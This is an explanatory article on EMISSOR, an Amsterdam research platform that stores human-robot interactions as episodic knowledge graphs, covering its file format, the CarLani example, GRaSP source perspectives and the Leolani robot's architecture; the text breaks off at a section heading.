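# EMISSOR, a platform for recording human-robot interaction as episodic memory

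## What problem was EMISSOR built to solve?

EMISSOR is an open-source software platform that records interactions between robots and people and turns the recordings into a memory that a program can search and reason over. The name is short for Episodic Memories and Interpretations with Situated Scenario-based Ontological References. Six researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam made it: Selene Báez Santamaría, Thomas Baier, Taewoon Kim, Lea Krause, Jaap Kruijt and Piek Vossen. Báez Santamaría, Baier and colleagues (2021) described the design in *EMISSOR*, a paper for the first Workshop on Multimodal Semantic Representations in June 2021. The university and the Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research funded the work, through Vossen's Spinoza grant, a grant to the Hybrid Intelligence Centre and a research project on social robots.

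The group studies agents that work with people, and wanted to know why such teams succeed or fail. Many failures involve reference, such as when the person means one box and the robot fetches another. To trace such a failure, a researcher needs a record of what the robot took each word and each face to refer to, which a video of the session does not provide.

A modality is one channel of an interaction, such as text, audio, image or video. A signal is one recorded item in a modality, such as an utterance or a camera frame. A segment is a marked part of a signal, such as a few characters or a box around a face. Referential grounding means linking a word, face or object in a recording to the particular person or thing it stands for.

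The link must point to a unique identifier, since two people can share a name. RDF, a web standard for storing knowledge, gives each person, place or object such an identifier, called a URI, which looks much like a web address. Statements about these items are written as triples of subject, predicate and object, such as *pills, located under, table*. A knowledge graph is a collection of triples. Triples that share an identifier are connected, so a program can get from the pills to the table, and from there to whatever else the graph holds about the table.

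Episodic memory is memory of particular events. *KnowRob 2.0* (Beetz, Beßler and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the deciding goal of a football world championship, which many people can replay in their heads years later. Robot builders have tried several ways to give machines a similar memory. The simplest, according to *Learning to Forget* (2026), is an explicit record in a log file, a database or an ontology (a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and their relations). Others train neural networks to compress the past into vectors, which is flexible but hard for a person to interpret. More recent work has foundation models write the memory as text. EMISSOR keeps an explicit record in the form of an episodic knowledge graph (eKG), a growing store of triples drawn from interactions, with the source and time of each claim.

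### Carl and Carla

Báez Santamaría and colleagues explain the problem with an invented scene. A face detector draws a box around a face in a video frame. Face recognition finds no match, so the software creates a new, unnamed identity of the type *person*. A moment later the detector boxes a second face, which belongs to Carl, who is already in the eKG. Then a voice asks, "Do you know my daughter Carla?", and the software maps that voice to Carl too.

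A language module then processes the sentence's text. It links "my" to the speaker, and so to Carl's identifier. It gives "Carla" a new identifier and adds a triple recording that she is Carl's daughter. The graph now contains an unnamed face and a named person who isn't linked to any face. Reasoning over the context may connect the two and identify the stranger in the first frame as Carla. The system can make this identification in hindsight only because it kept the early frame, the box and the nameless identity.

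The robot needs both the camera and the words to understand this scene. The camera can show two people next to each other, but here the robot can learn only from the sentence that one is the other's daughter. The sentence doesn't describe what Carla looks like, and the software can't resolve "my" until it has worked out who is talking. In a variant of the scene, a third person, Alice, says, "That is Carl and his daughter Carla." The robot then needs its earlier perceptions to work out whom Alice is pointing out, and her words to learn how the two are related.

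The hindsight step is a guess, though. Carl could ask the same question when Carla is at home and the face in the first frame belongs to a passer-by. The authors write only that the model "may" ground the face this way, and they present the scene as motivation without testing it. A system that makes such guesses has to keep them separate from what people said and be able to withdraw them.

### Leolani and the sources of claims

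The idea of keeping claims apart by source is older than EMISSOR. In *Leolani*, Vossen, Baez and colleagues (2018) describe a Pepper humanoid robot of the same name that they programmed to talk with people and learn from what they said. The researchers assumed that both people and machines make mistakes, so a robot that stores everything it hears or detects as fact will end up with contradictory facts.

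Their worked example concerns a man called Bram. Lenka tells the robot that Bram is laughing, and she is uncertain and surprised. Selene says that he is not. Lenka then agrees with Selene. Leolani's software stores a single claim, *Bram is laughing*, and attaches three mentions to it. Each mention has a speaker, a date and a perspective, meaning the speaker's attitude to the claim:

| Speaker | Attitude to "Bram is laughing" |
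|---|---|
| Lenka, first remark | confirms, uncertain, surprised |
| Selene | denies, certain |
| Lenka, second remark | denies, certain |

No one's statement overwrites anyone else's, and Lenka's change of mind stays on record. An expression detector could add a label for Bram's face, such as *sad*, with the sensor as the source. EMISSOR uses an existing RDF model for this, called GRaSP (Grounded Representation and Source Perspective).

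The paper's sample dialogues show what the robot does with such a store. Lenka mentions that Bram likes romantic movies, then leaves. Bram comes in and says he likes science fiction. A person can like both, but the software finds two values where it was set up for one, so the robot says it is surprised and repeats both statements, naming who made each one. In *A communicative robot to learn about us and the world*, Vossen, Baez Santamaria and colleagues (2019) distinguished cardinality conflicts, where a property allows only one value and the store holds two, from negation conflicts, where a person directly denies an earlier statement. They also tied what the robot learns to a context with its own place and time, so that laptops in two different places count as two objects and statements about them no longer seem to contradict each other.

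In one of the 2018 dialogues, the robot detects a cat, Bram says it is a rabbit, and the software relabels the image. When Selene later asks whether the robot has ever seen a cat, it answers no. Bram's correction has replaced the detector's reading, although the paper's own principle is to keep both. The dialogues are illustrations, and Vossen and colleagues left an empirical evaluation to future work.

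EMISSOR's developers call the record of who claims what a "theory of mind", though what they built is narrower than the term suggests. In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and perceptions to other people. Children acquire it as they develop, and it lets them understand that someone else believes something false or is only pretending. The Amsterdam group adopted one part of this, the recognition that different minds hold different things. Vossen and colleagues explained in 2019 that the robot keeps track of who said what, when and where. In EMISSOR, the sources include sensors as well as speakers.

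The robot's record of what people know and believe is much narrower than a human's understanding of them. In the EMISSOR paper's demonstration dialogue, Carl says he cannot find his pills, and the graph can then represent that Carl does not know where they are while the robot does. If Carl had searched the room in silence, a human onlooker would have reached the same conclusion, but a store of utterances and detections would not contain it unless another module inferred it. When Bram asks the robot Leolani whether it believes Lenka, the software looks for uncertainty or denial attached to her statement, finds none, and the robot answers that it believes her. That answer is based only on the lookup and does not take into account Lenka's motives or how she came to know.

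### What already existed in 2021

Báez Santamaría and colleagues found parts of what they wanted in earlier work. Labelled dialogue datasets were the most common. MELD, for example, contains scenes from the sitcom *Friends* with video, time-stamped dialogue and emotion labels, which suits it to training programs that recognise emotion in conversation. Other researchers had marked which characters the dialogue refers to in two seasons of the show. Báez Santamaría's team found no further link in MELD between the dialogue and the situation around it, and no goal for the conversation. Facebook's SIMMC connected dialogue to images, but only for furniture and fashion shopping. ALFRED paired spoken-style instructions with household tasks in a virtual world, but had no natural conversation apart from the task.

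Their deeper objection to all of these is that each label describes a single clip or turn, and the labels are never combined into an account of what a participant would know by the end.

Researchers use ELAN and Anvil to mark up audio and video by hand along a timeline. Both tools connect a conversation to its speakers, faces and gestures, but according to the EMISSOR paper, neither grounds referring expressions in the situation. An annotator can type "Carla" into a label, but a typed name is only text and can be ambiguous. Identifiers are meant to remove that ambiguity.

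openEASE, a web service from the University of Bremen, comes nearer, because it has an explicit memory. It stores what its makers call narrative-enabled episodic memories, or NEEMs. Each one combines a detailed recording of an activity (images, body poses, control signals) with a symbolic account of the actions, their purposes and their effects. In an example from Beetz and colleagues, a robot clears a table, and the memory contains the moment of a detection, the object the robot was looking for, the object it found and the region of the image where it found it. A user can then ask how the robot picked up a cup and with which arm. For physical work this is richer than anything in EMISSOR. The Amsterdam authors had three complaints: openEASE dealt with actions and hardly with conversation, outsiders could reach the data only through queries, and its memories did not support reasoning over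 conflicting information.

The complaint about access was probably too strong even then. The *NEEM Handbook*, by Beetz, Beßler and colleagues, describes a storage service where users can search for and download data sets. The handbook is undated, but its sample entry is from July 2020, about a year before the EMISSOR paper. It also warns that the storage cluster could be reached only from the university's internal network, so outsiders may well have had no access. Today EASE, the Bremen research centre behind the service, offers free storage and retrieval to anybody. *neem lab*, by Hawkin, Jongebloed and colleagues, adds that a shared ontology makes it possible to compare memories recorded with different tools, which is close to what EMISSOR is meant to do for conversations.

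KnowRob 2.0, the reasoning software underlying openEASE, already allowed its knowledge bases to disagree in 2018. It computes several hypotheses and checks them for plausibility and consistency, which helps a robot decide how to act. This differs from recording that Lenka holds one view and Selene another, which a conversational memory needs to do.

The gap on conversation has narrowed a little. *EASELAN* (2025) describes transferring an annotated data set of everyday human activity into openEASE, and Schultz and Putze, in *human biosignal lab*, list speech transcriptions among the annotations they make with the same software. But transcription alone does not solve the problem EMISSOR addresses, because a transcript of "put it over there" doesn't show which object or place is meant.

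Báez Santamaría and colleagues thought Microsoft's Platform for Situated Intelligence came closest to a complete solution. It is a framework for building systems that process several sensor streams at once, and it handles timing very well. *Platform for Situated Intelligence* (Bohus, Andrist and colleagues, 2021) explains how it can match, for example, a sound to a camera image by when each originated, however late either arrives, so that a second run over the same data gives the same pairing. It also includes a program for viewing and annotating the streams. But Báez Santamaría and colleagues objected that it did not store interactions in a shared representation and could not be used to share data independently of .NET, Microsoft's programming environment.

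The second half of that objection is wrong. Three months before the EMISSOR workshop, Bohus and colleagues described converting the platform's data to JSON, MessagePack and CSV, which programs outside .NET can read. The first half is right, because developers define their own data types and annotation schemes. Two laboratories can therefore both export readable JSON and still have no common way to record that two segments refer to the same person.

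Later development of *Platform for Situated Intelligence* has not changed this much. Its April 2022 release notes list tools for collecting and exporting data from Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset, and its March 2024 notes list a test system for assistants that guide people through tasks in mixed reality. These additions make it easier to get data out, but they do not supply a common store of identities and claims. Researchers still draw on the framework; *psiUnity* (2025), a platform for extended reality, cites it.

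### The eight requirements

The EMISSOR paper draws on these comparisons to list what a representation of multimodal interaction should provide. Microsoft's platform already handled parallel, timed streams well, and ALFRED had a virtual world. EMISSOR differs most from earlier datasets and tools in linking segments to identities and building a memory from those links.

1. Parallel streams in several modalities, which need not line up
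2. Segments with a position in time and space
3. Segments that can coincide, overlap or stand apart across modalities
4. Links from segments to unique identities in a knowledge graph
5. Relations of cause and coherence between segments in different modalities
6. Physical as well as virtual settings
7. A readable symbolic interpretation that accumulates as signals come in
8. An episodic memory in graph form that supports reasoning

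## How does EMISSOR turn a recording into a memory?

EMISSOR stores a recording as ordinary media files, along with lists of the parts that people or programs have labeled and the label given to each part. Software then extracts triples from those labels and adds them to the episodic knowledge graph.

The appendix to Báez Santamaría and colleagues' paper contains files from each step for a scene called CarLani, set in a home for elderly people with a care robot. Carl tells the robot, Leolani, that he needs his pills and cannot find them. Leolani detects them under the table and tells him, and Carl thanks it. The scene lasts about eleven seconds. The longer files are shortened, so the appendix is better for checking how the design works than for judging the whole data set.

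### The scenario folder and its clock

A scenario is one recorded interaction with its setting, participants, signals and annotations. On disk it is a folder:

```
carl-robot/
    audio/  image/  text/  video/
    rdf/
    carl-robot.json
    audio.json  image.json  text.json  video.json
```

The first four subfolders hold the recordings and `rdf` holds the triples. Each modality has a metadata file that lists its signals and everything marked in them. The file `carl-robot.json` describes the whole scenario. It lists Carl as the speaker, with an identifier and a birth date, 9 April 1995. Its list of objects is empty, although the scene is about pills and a table. It points only to the image and text metadata, so a program that started from this file would not find the sound or the video.

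The same file sets the ruler, the scale on which EMISSOR positions signals and segments. CarLani's ruler runs from 0 to 11,133 milliseconds. Carl's first utterance starts at 0, Leolani's reply at 3,933 and Carl's thanks at 7,133. The camera frames are on the same ruler, one per second, and each covers 33 milliseconds. Because every signal has its own position, signals from different modalities don't have to coincide. For example, the camera can detect the pills before the robot speaks.

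Each signal also has its own ruler. A camera frame's ruler is in pixels, 3,840 across and 1,080 down. An utterance's ruler is in characters, and Carl's first sentence, "I need to take my pills, but I cannot find them," runs from 0 to 48.

The appendix gives impossible times for Carl's last utterance, which starts at 10,976 and ends at 7,133. The plain transcript gives 7,133 as the start, so a person or a script probably swapped the two numbers. If so, the utterance ends just before the ruler does. Carl's first utterance starts and ends at 0, so it has no length. A program could still put the utterances in order, but it couldn't work out from these entries whether Carl was talking when the camera took a given frame. No check caught the impossible interval before publication. The appendix leaves out the entry for Leolani's reply, and two bad entries are too few to tell how common such errors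 are in the full data.

### From a box to a person

In the first camera frame, the segment is a box with corners at (2830, 241) and (3034, 521). The frame joins two camera views, Carl's on the left and Leolani's on the right. The box is in Leolani's view, where Carl's face should be.

A mention links the box to one or more annotations. (The paper's text calls such a link a "perception" when the segment is audio or video, but the files use "Mention" for everything.) Each annotation has four attributes:

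- its type, here *person*
- its value, here a face that belongs to a particular individual
- its source, here *machine*
- a timestamp for when a program or person made it

The face is grounded because the individual in the value has the same identifier as Carl in the scenario file. The name next to the identifier is "Speaker" rather than "Carl", but programs match the identifier and ignore the name.

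EMISSOR locates words the same way, using character positions instead of corners. In Carl's sentence, "I" occupies positions 0 to 1, "pills" 18 to 23, and the full stop 47 to 48. The text annotations in the appendix only mark these segments as tokens, meaning words or punctuation marks. Grounding the "I" would require another annotation on the same character, containing Carl's identifier. The format allows this because a segment can have any number of annotations and one annotation can build on another.

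The face annotations also include an estimate of Carl's age, which is 23 in the first frame and 21 one second later. The knowledge graph dates the scene to 12 March 2021, when someone with Carl's registered birth date would have been 25. EMISSOR stores each estimate with its time and still links both face boxes to Carl. The design should work this way, because it lets a researcher see later how unsteady the age detector was.

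The annotations are less useful for explaining the error. Neither estimate has a margin of error. The only figure resembling a confidence score is a "faceprob" of 1.0, which presumably means full confidence that the box contained a face, not that the age was correct. The source is listed only as "machine", so nobody can trace the error to a particular program or version. The appendix doesn't show whether any part of the system compared the estimates with the birth date, since its triples don't mention Carl's age.

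The timestamps are inconsistent too. Those on the words are calendar times from 22 March 2021, ten days after the scene, while those on the faces, 0 and 1,000, are positions in the recording. A program that selects the most recent annotation of each kind would have to account for the same attribute holding two kinds of time.

### Why the files come in two formats

EMISSOR stores its metadata files in JSON-LD and its triples in RDF. JSON is a plain text format of named fields and values that nearly every programming language can read. JSON-LD adds a "context", a table that maps the short field names to web identifiers. Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2020) designed *JSON-LD 1.1* so that programmers can use a file as ordinary JSON without knowing RDF, while RDF software can read the same file as triples.

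This suits recordings, which produce many small entries. The entry for a single full stop in Carl's sentence takes 28 lines in print, and a graph that contained every full stop would be slower to search and no more informative. A researcher who only wants to plot face boxes can read the JSON and ignore the rest. Báez Santamaría and colleagues say in their software repository that EMISSOR also works without a knowledge graph.

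Interpretations have to accumulate across modalities and sessions, and RDF's shared identifiers make this possible. RDF also has a query language, SPARQL, and gives access to public knowledge graphs such as Wikidata.

EMISSOR's memory also depends on RDF's named graphs. A named graph is a set of triples with its own identifier, as defined in W3C's *RDF 1.1 Concepts and Abstract Syntax*. In TriG, the file format that EMISSOR uses for its triples, that identifier can also appear inside other triples, as W3C's *RDF 1.2 TriG* explains. A developer can therefore put a statement in a named graph and add statements about that graph, such as who made the claim and how sure they were, so that the software can store what Leolani said without treating it as true.

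The two formats need to use the same terms, but in the appendix they differ on "Mention". The JSON-LD context maps it to a term from the GRaSP vocabulary, while the RDF file takes it from an older vocabulary, GAF. A query for one term would miss the other unless the ontology declares them equivalent.

### What SEM and GRaSP contribute

Neither RDF nor JSON-LD has anything to do with robots or conversations in particular. EMISSOR takes its vocabulary for these from two existing models.

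The Simple Event Model (SEM) describes who did what, where and when. Each event is a separate item linked to its actors, place and time. Van Hage, Malaisé and colleagues, in *Design and use of the Simple Event Model (SEM)*, kept the model's assumptions to a minimum so that historians, geographers and others could use it with their own vocabularies. In CarLani, the main events are acts of communication and perception. Leolani's reply is an event with Leolani as its actor, and the detection of the pills is an event with the front camera as its actor. Both events belong to a context with a date and a place, and the place is a home in Apeldoorn.

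*GRaSP* (Fokkens, Vossen and colleagues, 2017) adds sources and their attitudes, using a model with three layers. Instances are the people, things and events in some presumed world. Mentions are the pieces of text, sound or image that refer to them. Attributions record the stance a source takes, such as certainty, denial or emotion. In the paper's example, one text affirms that measles vaccination causes deaths and another denies it, but both mentions point to the same causal statement.

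They admitted that the example is simplified. The text they treat as a denial credits vaccination with preventing 17.1 million deaths, and a person could believe that and still think that vaccines sometimes kill. GRaSP can represent prevention as a separate relation, but a person or program has to notice the difference. Remarks like this are common in conversation, and a robot that reduces each one to a claim plus a yes or no will sometimes record a disagreement where there is none.

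The practice of storing conflicting information and resolving it later goes back to *GAF* (Fokkens, van Erp and colleagues, 2013), the framework that GRaSP incorporates. Fokkens and colleagues worked with news reports from January 2009 that mention a catastrophe "four years ago". Subtracting four years gives 2005, but the catastrophe, a tsunami, struck on 26 December 2004. GAF can store both dates until someone has enough information to choose between them.

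GAF groups statements by origin, so everything from one newspaper article goes into one named graph. CarLani gives each claim its own graph and attaches the sources to it, so a researcher can start from one place and find everyone who has taken a position on the pills.

### The pills under the table

Leolani's reply produces this named graph, shown here without its web prefixes:

```
pills_locatedunder_table {
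    pills  locatedUnder  table
}
```

Four larger graphs hold the information around it:

| Graph | What it contains about the pills |
|---|---|
| Instances | `pills` and `table`, from the reply; `pills-277239` and `table-208510`, from the camera |
| Interactions | Leolani's reply and the camera's detection as events, with the date and place |
| Claims | "pills located under table", linked to the reply; "Leolani sees `pills-277239`" and "Leolani sees `table-208510`", linked to the detection |
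| Perspectives | the reply, from Leolani, marked CERTAIN and POSITIVE; the detection, from the front camera, marked PROBABLE |

Leolani replied, "I found them. They are under the table." The reply doesn't contain the word "pills", so a program or an annotator must have used Carl's earlier sentence to get from "they" to `pills`. EMISSOR is meant to capture this kind of reference. But the mention covers all 39 characters of the reply, not just the pronoun. GRaSP has one relation for the exact words that refer to something and a looser one for a passage that mentions it somewhere. In CarLani, the looser one links the pills to the reply, so a researcher studying a misunderstood pronoun would first have to find it in the text.

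The reply is labelled as certain, as affirming the claim, and as neutral in both emotion and sentiment. The detection is only probable, so the robot spoke with more confidence than its camera data justified. The reply counts as CERTAIN because "They are under the table" contains no "maybe". The label describes how a speaker words a claim and does not measure the evidence for it, so a program that ranked claims by this label would put a confidently worded guess above a cautiously worded observation.

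The PROBABLE label's identifier, `pills_locatedunder_table_PROBABLE`, is also misleading. It suggests that the camera supports the claim about the pills' location, but the camera's mention refers only to the claims that Leolani sees some pills and that Leolani sees a table. A person who reads the identifier will think there are two sources for "under", when the links lead to only one, the robot's own remark. The file does not connect that remark to the detection that presumably prompted it.

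### Asking where the pills are

To find the pills, a program can search in SPARQL for a triple in which `pills` is located under something. It takes the name of the graph containing the triple, looks up the mentions that refer to that name, and reads their source and attitude. It finds that the pills are under the table, with Leolani as the source and certainty as the attitude.

Carl does not know this yet. The diagram by Báez Santamaría and colleagues shows his ignorance as negative polarity, the same kind of value as a denial, attached to his first utterance. The appendix lists the file containing the triples for that utterance but does not print it, so readers can check Leolani's half of the example but have to rely on the paper's description for Carl's.

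Carl learns where the pills are within seconds, so his knowledge changes during the scene. The RDF file dates the scene only to the day and gives no separate time for Leolani's reply, while the JSON-LD files record times in milliseconds. To find out what Carl knew at second three and at second eight, a program has to combine the RDF and JSON-LD files or rely on the numbering of the utterances.

Anyone querying the store also has to request the source of a claim every time. In an example from Vossen and colleagues, Lenka and Selene both end up denying that Bram is laughing, and the claim stays in the store with their denials attached. That 2018 version listed a claim's subject, predicate and object as separate properties, so the claim never appeared as a normal triple. CarLani stores it as a normal triple, which makes it simpler to search for but also easier to misuse, since a query that skips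 the perspectives would return a claim that everyone has denied just as it would return one that everyone accepts.

*Evaluating Agent Interactions Through Episodic Knowledge Graphs* (2022) describes how Leolani's developers wrote query patterns by hand to find such conflicts, along with uncertainty and gaps in knowledge. RDF makes these queries possible, but the robot can detect only the kinds of conflict that someone has written a query for.

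### One set of pills or two?

According to the paper, annotations that share an identifier automatically link the modalities, and in CarLani the pillbox has the same identifier in the image and in the conversation. In the printed RDF file, however, the reply refers to the pillbox as `pills`, while the camera detection has the identifier `pills-277239`. The table also has two different identifiers.

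A query for the location of `pills` returns "under the table". The same query for `pills-277239`, the object that the camera detected, returns only that Leolani saw it and that it was in the home. The file classifies `pills-277239` as pills but doesn't link it to the pills Carl is looking for.

It is reasonable to keep the two separate, because Carl may own several packets and the one under the table could be last month's. A cautious system would give the detected object its own identifier and add the link as a further interpretation, with a source and a degree of certainty. RDF users have a standard relation for this, *sameAs*, which declares that two identifiers refer to the same thing. The printed file uses it once, for Leolani, who has one identifier as a robot and another as a speaker. But instead of linking those two identifiers, it declares the robot identical to the claim that Leolani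 knows Leolani.

The folder also contains `episodic_memory.trig`, which the appendix doesn't print and which could supply the missing link between the two sets of pills. Still, this is the most serious mismatch in the example, because the authors found that earlier datasets and tools lacked links from segments to shared identities.

### How far the 2021 version met its requirements

Of the eight requirements, the design best handles those about time. The shared ruler lets signals coincide, overlap or occur separately, and the faulty times in CarLani are data errors that a simple check could catch. The design handles relations of cause and coherence less well. Báez Santamaría and colleagues describe the ruler as a basis for "potential" causal relations. The printed files show that Leolani spoke after Carl, but have no entry to record that Leolani was answering him.

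Báez Santamaría and colleagues left most spatial grounding to future work. They made spatial rulers optional and wrote that they had so far grounded segments only in time, in interactions without movement or navigation. A box in pixels locates Carl's face in an image but not in the room, and "under the table" is a relation between two identifiers, with no coordinates. That relation is enough to tell Carl where to look, but a robot that had to fetch the pills would need a position from some other system.

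The weakest part was the step from a name or face to an identity. For recordings that did not come from the robot, EMISSOR includes a baseline script that searches the knowledge graph and takes the first matching name. If a grandfather and grandson are both called Carl, the script will pick whichever comes first. If that is the grandfather, later claims about the grandson's pills would accumulate under the grandfather's identifier, whereas in an ordinary labelled dataset the mistake would be one wrong label. The name on the record would still look right. The authors planned to replace the script with state-of-the-art software for ambiguous references, and listed the automatic linking of segments to identities among their next steps.

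## How does the robot Leolani use EMISSOR?

Leolani's software uses EMISSOR to save conversations and to pass messages between its parts during them. Leolani began as a Pepper robot in 2018, and the name now also refers to a software platform that runs on ordinary computers as well as on a Pepper. *A Modular Architecture for Creating Multimodal Agents* (Baier, Baez Santamaria and Vossen, 2022) describes how the platform works. A journal version followed in December 2025.

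### The event bus

The platform is made up of components, programs that each do one job, such as recognising speech. They communicate through an event bus, a shared message queue in which every message has a topic, such as "audio-in" or "text-out". A component waits for messages on certain topics, processes them, and publishes the results under another topic for other components to use. To make a new agent, a developer chooses the components and sets their topics in a configuration file.

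The simplest agent the team built is a spoken version of Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot, which looks for trigger phrases and returns a ready-made response. Its components detect speech, transcribe it, choose a response and read it aloud, and a controller mutes the microphone while the robot is speaking. EMISSOR can record all of this, but the agent learns nothing from it, whereas Leolani learns because it has more components between the transcript and the reply.

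### From a spoken sentence to a reply

In an example from Baier and colleagues, Carl tells the robot, "I am from Amsterdam." The sentence passes through these steps:

| Component | What it does | Adds to EMISSOR | Adds to the eKG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone | records the sound | audio signal | nothing |
| Speech detection | marks the part that contains speech | annotation on the audio | nothing |
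| Speech recognition | transcribes it | text signal | nothing |
| Mention detection | finds words that refer to people or things | annotations on the text | nothing |
| Mention identification | links those words to identifiers | identifiers, as annotations | a triple linking each identifier to a position in the utterance |
| Triple extraction | turns the sentence into triples | the triples | the triples, as claims with Carl as their source |
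| Knowledge representation | runs queries around the new claim | nothing | nothing further |
| Response generation | puts one of the results into words | text signal | nothing |
| Speech synthesis | reads the reply aloud | audio signal | nothing |

The triples are saved in both stores, because EMISSOR keeps them on disk as one more modality. Another component checks the text for emotion and adds a label to EMISSOR and sometimes to the speaker's perspective in the eKG.

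This design improves on the CarLani files, in which the mention of the pills covered the robot's whole reply. Linking an identifier to a position in the utterance lets a researcher find the exact word. The 2021 script took the first matching name, whereas the identification component can use the context and earlier encounters. If the identity is still unclear, the robot can ask, "Which waiter?" When the camera detects an unknown face, the software creates a new identity with an estimated age and gender, and another component asks for the person's name, as the robot could have done with the stranger in the scene with Carl and Carla.

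Triple extraction is riskier. The sample triple in the 2022 paper is *Carl, live-in, Amsterdam*. Someone from Amsterdam may have moved away, so a program that derived this triple from Carl's sentence would record him as the source of a claim he never made.

If Carl asks a question instead, a component turns it into a SPARQL query. The reply can include who supplied the information, when, and how certain they were.

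### How the two stores correspond

| EMISSOR | eKG |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Context, with a place and a time |
| Signal | Event |
| Text signal | Claim, with a speaker as source and a perspective that can include certainty, denial, sentiment and emotion |
| Image signal | Perception, with a sensor as source and only a degree of certainty |

Signals and claims match less closely than the table suggests. A greeting produces a text signal but no claim, because it contains nothing to learn. Many signals can also support one claim, as in the exchange about Bram laughing. *Coaching Diabetes Patients by Conversational AI through Event-centric Knowledge Graphs* (Vossen, 2026) shows a claim with seven mentions.

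A person can deny that the pills are on the table, but the restriction on perceptions leaves a camera's perspective with no value for denial. The robot therefore has no obvious way to record that it looked at the table and saw no pills.

The agent's memory has limits in practice, although neither store forgets anything and Baier and colleagues describe the memory as limitless. In *Knowledge-centered conversational agents with a drive to learn*, Báez Santamaría (2024) warns that an eKG can grow quickly, which makes it slow to query and hard to fit into a computer's working memory. Báez Santamaría's proposed remedies include dividing the graph by time, source or type of knowledge, and summarising it.

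### Why the messages use EMISSOR's format

The messages on the event bus contain EMISSOR data. Microphones and cameras publish signals, and the components that interpret these signals publish mentions, each with its segment and annotations. A storage component can save these messages without converting them.

The shared format also makes components interchangeable. If a new speech recogniser accepts EMISSOR audio signals and publishes EMISSOR text signals, the developer only has to connect it to the old one's topics. Both recognisers can also run at once, and the agent can combine their results by voting. Software from elsewhere needs a wrapper to convert its input and output, but the developer writes it only once and can usually leave the original code unchanged.

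Even with a common format, one object detector may label a thing "cup" and another "mug", and a voting system would count this as disagreement unless someone had matched the labels. Voting also requires knowing which program produced each annotation. Baier and colleagues write that all EMISSOR data structures include the source, but a source as vague as CarLani's "machine" would not distinguish two face detectors.

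### Thoughts, drives and intentions

Once a claim is in the eKG, Leolani can use it to decide what to say next. A component runs fixed SPARQL queries on the part of the graph around the new claim. Báez Santamaría produced a set of eight queries, which look for gaps, analogies, conflicts, overlaps and novelties.

Gaps and analogies depend on the ontology. If the ontology includes occupations for people and the graph contains none for Carl, the query finds a gap. Conflicts, overlaps and novelties depend on what the agent has already stored. The agent treats anything missing from the graph as unknown, whereas many dialogue systems would treat it as false, so a gap gives the agent a reason to ask.

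Vossen calls the patterns that these queries find "thoughts" and says the agent has a "drive" to improve its knowledge graph. These terms make the mechanism sound more sophisticated than it is. A thought is a match for a query that a developer wrote, and the drive is the goal the software uses to choose which match to turn into a question or remark.

Báez Santamaría illustrates this with Lupe, a diabetes patient, who tells the agent, "Yesterday I went swimming with my friends. It was great!" The eKG already has a record of a swim from a week earlier, when Lupe went alone and sounded neutral. The software finds three things to follow up: whether Lupe's mood has really improved, how often Lupe swims, and whether Lupe likes company. It chooses the last and asks, "Do you prefer doing activities with friends or alone?"

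The question is sensible, and a system with no record of the earlier swim would have had less reason to ask it. Two swims are weak evidence of a preference, so it is good that the system asks Lupe instead of storing the preference as a fact.

The choice between possible questions can be random, scripted or learned. Báez Santamaría experimented with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different options and learns to favour those that earn a higher score. When the score was the total number of triples in the graph, the agent learned to ask directly about missing values. These results are preliminary, and the score is flawed because it rises as much for a trivial or false triple as for a useful one.

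Developers control the overall course of a conversation through intentions. An intention is a goal, such as greeting someone, getting consent to keep the recording or saying goodbye. It determines which components are active until the agent has met the goal. One intention in the 2022 platform passes the conversation to Blenderbot, a language model trained on conversations, so developers could already choose between replies based on the eKG and replies from a language model.

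Báez Santamaría's 2024 paper uses the eKG and cites the EMISSOR paper for its design, but does not describe saving any recordings in EMISSOR. Its framework can run as a text chat or on a robot. The robot version relies on Baier and colleagues' platform, which supports EMISSOR recording.

### An agent that keeps a diary

Vossen, Báez Santamaría and Baier (2024), in *A Conversational Agent for Structured Diary Construction*, applied these ideas to health care. Their agent talks to a patient regularly and builds a timeline of the patient's life. The intended users are frail older people, people with diabetes and people recovering from cancer treatment. Sensors in the home can detect some daily activities, but they miss a walk outside, a plan for next week or how the person felt about an activity.

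The timeline has three periods: before the previous conversation, between that conversation and this one, and the future. The agent begins with the middle period. If the patient had planned a lunch with a sister, it asks whether the lunch took place. It then asks for details, such as what they ate, and for the patient's view ("How was it for you?"). If the patient now denies that the lunch happened, the eKG keeps the event and adds the denial to the earlier mentions.

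The agent uses thresholds for density and saturation to decide when to stop. Density is the share of expected events it has found for a period, and saturation is the share of expected details it has found for an event. The agent also gives up after a set number of failed attempts, which matters when the person it is talking to is tired or ill.

Vossen and colleagues built a scripted first version that uses the event bus and the eKG, and left user tests to future work. Like Báez Santamaría's paper, theirs cites EMISSOR but doesn't describe using it to record conversations.

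The diary also makes less use of the eKG's main strength than Leolani does. The patient is the only source, so the agent accepts whatever the patient confirms unless it has other evidence. It can detect when the patient contradicts an earlier statement, but if the patient consistently misremembers something, the diary would contain the error.

Placing events on a timeline is also harder than it looks in the lunch example. In later work on diabetes, Vossen counted 2,376 time expressions in conversations that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had written for this work. Only 19 referred to a point in time, such as "today", while 1,019 were vague, such as "sometimes". Most of the rest were ranges or recurring times. Real patients may talk differently, but they are probably not much more precise about time.

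### Fluency and control

*A modular architecture for creating multimodal embodied agents* (Baier, Báez Santamaría and Vossen, 2025) justifies the platform more broadly by the need to balance flexibility and control. A flexible agent responds fluently in any context, which language models do well. A controllable agent gives transparent responses that follow explicit goals and principles. In the paper's design, intentions supply the goals, and the eKG supplies a long-term memory that connects one conversation to the next.

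The argument for transparency is convincing but limited. When Leolani answers from the eKG, a researcher can trace the answer to a claim and its source. If the claim is wrong, a developer can correct it without retraining anything. An answer that a language model produces from its training can't be traced this way. In the diary paper, the same three authors add that combining an eKG with a language model lowers the risk of hallucination (fluent but false output), though they did not measure this.

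However, the trail covers only what happens inside the graph. In Vossen's 2026 design, one language model outside the graph helps interpret what people say, and another puts the response into words. Either can introduce an error that the graph won't prevent.

An example on the input side comes from the diabetes conversations, where the coach asks a patient called Ali whether he has been tracking his food intake. GPT-3.5, which Vossen used to extract activities, listed "tracking food intake" as something Ali was currently doing before he had answered. Ali said yes in the next turn, but if he had said no, the extracted data would have contained a false activity taken from the coach's question, and an explicit graph would have preserved it.

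### Giving the graph to a language model

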